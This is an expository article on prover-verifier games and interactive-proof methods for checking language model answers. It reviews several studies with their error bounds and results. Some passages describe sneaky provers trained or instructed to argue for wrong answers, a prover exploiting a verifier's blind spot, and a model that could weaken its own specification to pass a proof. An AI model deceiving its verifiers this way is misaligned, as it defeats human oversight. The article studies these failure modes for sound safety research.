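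A model that could edit the specification might replace "returns the list in sorted order" with "returns a list" and prove that instead. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* therefore keeps the specification fixed and audits what the model submits, and the audit can overrule the verifier. The proof still shows only that the program meets the formal specification, which may not capture what the client wanted.

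Many programs can meet one specification, so Amit and colleagues extend their definitions to questions with several right answers and to answers that are nearly right. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 100, and an error of up to 2 is tolerable. The verifier must accept 25 from an honest prover and reject 28 from any prover, but it may accept or reject 26. Their current methods still need a separately trained model for each kind of question.

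The method requires a proof system for the task. Shamir's theorem guarantees one for every problem in PSPACE, but the honest prover may need far more time than any network has, and training cannot fix this. If the client wants error messages that "sound friendly", nobody can write a verifier and prove it sound without consulting people, so the task again requires spot checks, which need robustness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* still separates false acceptance from the ability to prove true claims, and allows the person doing the checks to make mistakes. But someone must supply a bound for each application on how often a check passes a false claim, and nobody knows how to derive one for a judgment of tone.

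## Trained and human verifiers: how much of the guarantee survives

A badly trained prover may fail to convince a hand-written verifier of true answers, but the verifier will still reject false ones. A verifier that learned its questions from examples may accept false answers, as may a person who tires or misreads a line. Experiments can measure how often these verifiers err with particular provers, but drawing conclusions about other provers requires bounding the verifier's errors in advance.

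### Learned questions about graphs and programs

Hammond and Adam-Day tested their protocols on two tasks. In the first, the prover claims that two graphs are isomorphic. The dataset has 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each, and half the pairs are isomorphic. Both players use graph neural networks, which describe each point by its neighbours, then by its neighbours' neighbours, and so on, one step per layer. The prover has five layers and the verifier two. A two-layer network cannot tell the graphs apart in about 70% of the non-isomorphic pairs, so a verifier that accepts whenever it finds no difference classifies roughly 65% of all pairs correctly.

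Only nip, where the verifier questions one prover, improved on this kind of unaided judgment. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that the task suits nip because the verifier can pick a random point in one graph, ask for its counterpart in the other and compare the two. The verifier can't ask in the one-message game, and this strategy seems harder to learn with two provers. The result also partly reflects the limit of one pair of points per message, since a prover allowed to send the whole renaming could have proved the claim in one message.

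The second task is a real version of the programming example. Hammond and Adam-Day used 4,877 programming problems with human-written solutions. For each problem, they kept one correct solution, had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into another, and checked that the buggy version failed at least one test. GPT-4o served as the provers and GPT-4o-mini as the verifiers. Both models date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. Training took eight rounds of *expert iteration*, in which the models hold conversations and each model is then fine-tuned on the ones that earned it a reward.

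Every protocol did somewhat better on new programs than a verifier trained to judge alone. The largest gains, around 11% in accuracy, came from nip and mnip, the version of nip with two isolated provers. To approximate the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day ran the trained models ten times on each test program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. This count was lowest for mnip.

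This count is a lenient measure of worst-case error. A verifier that misjudges a program with probability 0.6 has only a 0.6% chance of doing so ten times in a row, yet taking the majority verdict over repeated runs of the protocol would make its errors on that program more frequent. The count also combines broken programs that are always accepted with working programs that are always rejected.

It is also unclear why the second prover helped. In theory, two isolated provers are useful because the verifier can catch them contradicting each other. But in the sample mnip conversations that Hammond and Adam-Day print, the verifier asks the two provers different questions in every round, so it has few chances to catch a contradiction. The gain may come simply from asking more questions, though a few conversations aren't enough to tell.

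### How the training scheme changed the ranking

Debate did worse than nip and mnip at first because its verifier rejected too many programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that the prover arguing for rejection has the easier job, because it only needs to point to one bug while its opponent has to defend every line. Expert iteration then made the verifier's bias toward rejection worse. A verifier that rejects nearly everything is right mostly about broken programs, so most of the conversations it learns from end in rejection. The verifier that judged alone had the same problem.

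In a second version of the training, called *stabilised*, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the correct one in a share of the conversations that started at 80% and fell steadily to zero. Every protocol then had fewer programs that the verifier always misjudged, and debate did particularly well. The accuracy of the verifier that judged alone rose sharply, while the protocols' average accuracy changed little, with some gaining and others losing. So part of the original 11% arose because the first version of the training held back the verifier used for comparison.

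Neither version used the methods the theory calls for. Theorem 8 concerns worst-case losses and a verifier that anticipates the prover's best reply. On the programming task, each model instead learned from its own successful conversations, and nobody searched for new programs that would fool the verifier.

Even perfect test results would be weak evidence of soundness. The test set contains about 490 broken programs. If the verifier rejected them all, we could be 95% confident that the tested prover gets fewer than about 0.6% of similar programs accepted. A prover not used in training or testing might do much better, especially if it can choose which program to submit.

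### Solutions that a weaker model can check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to train language models this way. A strong model wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, either as a "helpful" prover arguing for right answers or as a "sneaky" prover arguing for wrong ones. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Over several rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

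Kirchner and colleagues also had people check the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, even though the small verifier model became harder to deceive.

Training the helpful prover to be easy to check also made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*.

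*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, avoids the tax by dividing the prover's work between a *solver* and a *translator*. The solver trains only to find correct answers and then stays fixed. The translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that the verifier can check them. It has to keep the solver's answer when it plays the faithful role, but in the sneaky role it sees the correct answer and has to argue for a different one.

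Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which three conditions hold:

- *Faithfulness:* the faithful translation always gives the solver's answer.
- *Completeness:* the verifier accepts the faithful translation whenever that answer is right.
- *Soundness:* the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

Completeness here doesn't require the solver to be right, so a system that often errs can still meet all three conditions. The proof resembles the one for the original one-message game and makes the same strong assumption that an error-free verifier is available. Its rewards also differ slightly from the experiment's. In the theorem, the faithful translator gains by being convincing even if the solver is wrong, whereas in training Kim and Lee penalised its most convincing translations of wrong answers.

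They trained a solver and translator based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and a verifier with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 new maths problems, the results were as follows:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax disappeared. This was almost bound to happen, because the translator's reward depends on keeping the answer. A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would score just as well on this measure. The translations are useful only if they are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They report that the text became shorter and more structured, and that in the second round of training the sneaky translator took longer to find arguments that fooled the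 verifier.

The ordinary game's prover had to write the checkable solution directly, without working through the problem first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could also explain part of the game's low score.

### Questioning models without training them

*Prover-verifier deliberation* keeps the conversation between prover and verifier but trains neither model. In *Trust but Verify*, João Sedoc, Baotong Zhang and Dean Foster have one language model, the prover, answer a multiple-choice question and support its answer with three to five claims. A second model, the verifier, accepts, rejects, or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. If the verifier accepts and the prover never changed its answer, the system reports the answer with high confidence. *Trust but Verify* claims no soundness or completeness for this method and examines only whether answers reported with high confidence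 are right more often than the others.

Their later paper, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, splits the results by whether the first answer was right, which is closer to how soundness and completeness are defined. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and the results for Humanity's Last Exam cover 513 questions. "Accepted" means accepted without a change of answer, and the last column is the share of false answers accepted plus the share of true answers not accepted.

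| Questions | Prover and verifier | False answers accepted | True answers accepted | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 | 0.48 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 | 0.50 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 | 0.80 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 | 1.07 |
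| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 | 0.63 |

A valid proof system needs a sum below 1 even on the worst questions and against the worst prover. These sums are averages with one particular prover, so the worst-case sums are probably higher. With Sonnet and Haiku on Humanity's Last Exam, even the average is slightly above 1, so tossing a coin would have worked about as well as using the verifier. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all.

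To test dishonest provers, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc gave Sonnet the right answer to each GPQA question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 false answers. When they also told Sonnet that it was arguing with a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance. Soundness fails on a question if *any* strategy succeeds, and the two strategies together fooled Haiku on between 18 and 30 questions (9% to 15%), depending on how many questions they had in common. A prover trained against Haiku might fool it more often.

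Haiku missed about 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes, a larger share than it missed of Sonnet's deliberate lies under either instruction. This is probably because a model makes honest mistakes on hard questions, where a weaker verifier is also likely to go wrong, whereas the lies covered easy questions too.

Questioning was not clearly better than asking again. When Sonnet answered each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. *Trust but Verify* reports that Haiku's questioning selected 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right. When Haiku's instructions required at least one challenge, it selected 65%, with 89.9% right. The later paper gives a different figure for this pair, with 55% selected and 93.5% of those right. Questioning took fewer model calls, about three to six per question instead of eight.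 It also caught different mistakes, since 96.3% of the answers that both methods selected were right.

### A verifier that makes mistakes while checking

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also analyse the case where a person reviews a language model's claim and may carry out some checks wrongly. In each round, the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, accepts it once they have enough evidence, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

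Two bounds describe what can go wrong in a round:

- *False passes:* if the person carries out the check correctly, a false claim passes with probability at most q, whatever the model answers.
- *Mistakes in checking:* the person carries out the check correctly with probability at least c.

A false claim fails if the person makes no mistake and the check exposes the flaw, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). It therefore passes with probability at most

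b = 1 − c(1 − q).

For q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, b is 0.55.

The person keeps a score that starts at 1, divides it by b after each passed check, and sets it to zero after a failed one. A false claim passes each check with probability at most b, so its score doesn't grow on average. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the person accepts only when the score reaches at least 20, they therefore accept a false claim with probability at most 5%. This bound holds against any prover, including one that adapts its answers to earlier questions. With b = 0.55, reaching 20 takes six passed checks.

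For a true claim, the model must also give an adequate answer, which it does with probability at least a. Each round then succeeds with probability at least ac, and all K rounds succeed with probability at least (ac)^K. If the model never fails but the person makes a mistake in one in ten checks, all six rounds of a six-round protocol succeed with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the theorem allows the person to reject nearly half of all true claims.

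### Five rounds or ten

Requiring a claim to pass more rounds makes the verifier less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. Suppose a false claim passes each round with probability 0.5 and a true one with probability 0.95. If rounds are independent, a false claim passes all of five rounds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and a true one with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten rounds, these probabilities fall to about 0.1% and 60%.

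A reviewer who wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 70% of true ones must use five or six rounds. If the limit for false claims is 1%, no number of rounds works, because getting below 1% takes seven rounds, after which the reviewer accepts only 69.8% of true claims.

Tolerating a few failures, as a majority vote does, avoids much of this loss. If a verifier runs 20 rounds and allows up to four failures, it accepts a false claim with probability 0.6% and rejects a true one with probability 0.3%.

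All these figures change if the verifier repeats its mistakes from round to round. In the extreme case, it makes the same judgment in every round, so it accepts 50% of false claims and 95% of true ones no matter how many rounds there are.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose the verifier always accepts a fixed 10% of false claims and always rejects a fixed 4% of true claims. Its error rates on the remaining claims are low enough to keep its average single-round error rates at 0.5 for false claims and 0.05 for true claims.

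| Verifier's mistakes | False claims accepted, 5 rounds | False claims accepted, 10 rounds | True claims accepted, 5 rounds | True claims accepted, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 0.1% | 77% | 60% |
| Partly repeated | 12% | 10% | 91% | 86% |
| The same every round | 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% |

Correlated errors make the verifier accept more true claims and more false ones. Completeness improves because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer true claims. Soundness gets worse, and more rounds no longer fix it, because the false acceptance rate can't fall below 10%, the share of claims in the blind spot. A prover that knows about the blind spot can choose its claims from there and will succeed every time.

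Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's theorems require the bounds to hold for every false claim separately and after every possible conversation, but they do not assume independent rounds. A verifier with a blind spot fails this requirement, because for some claims the true value of b is 1 and a passed check is no evidence. An average measured over many claims would still be 0.5. The theorems leave the difficult task of justifying the bounds to whoever uses them.

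### Where the bounds could come from

If the verifier picks its checks at random, the task itself can provide the bound on false passes. Suppose a model claims that a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. The person picks a random vector t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong, the results differ with probability at least 1/2, so q is 1/2 whatever the model says. Picking a new t for each check also prevents any false claim from consistently escaping the check, though a claim could still pass because of an error the person consistently misses.

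Zhang, Foster and Sedoc compare five of these checks with multiplying the tables in full. They assume that the model and the person each succeed about 99% of the time in each short check, and that the person gets the full multiplication right about 94% of the time. The short checks then accept a false claim with probability at most 3.3% and a true one with probability at least 91%. For the full multiplication, the bounds are 6.2% and 94%. But these success rates are invented for illustration, and the full multiplication meets the same targets if it is somewhat easier than assumed.

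Random checks are much weaker when a flaw affects only one item on a long list. If a conference schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, a random check picks the broken one with probability 1/100. If the person carries out 90% of checks correctly, it takes 332 passed checks to bring the probability of false acceptance below 5%, and hardly any correct schedule would pass them all. Checking each requirement once would be more sensible.

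People also want to follow up on suspicious answers instead of always checking at random. They can do so without losing the guarantee if each round keeps a fixed chance of a random check, but only the random checks count towards the bound. If one check in five is random, the schedule needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332.

The bound on human mistakes is harder to justify. It has to hold even when a model arranges accurate answers so that the person is more likely to misread them. A success rate averaged over people or tasks doesn't establish this. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc tested no human reviewers, and the experiments they cite suggest caution. In one, judges who each saw a single step of an argument caught some of the invalid ones, but they disagreed widely about individual steps and their combined verdict was unreliable. In another, judges questioned a person who argued for a single answer,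 and many of their errors arose because that person obscured the relevant evidence.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc propose a study in which people review the same claims within the same total time in one of three ways: all at once, through small checks with the evidence laid out in advance, or through small checks with a model supplying evidence on request. Comparing the first two would show whether smaller checks help, and comparing the last two would show whether being able to ask the model for evidence helps.
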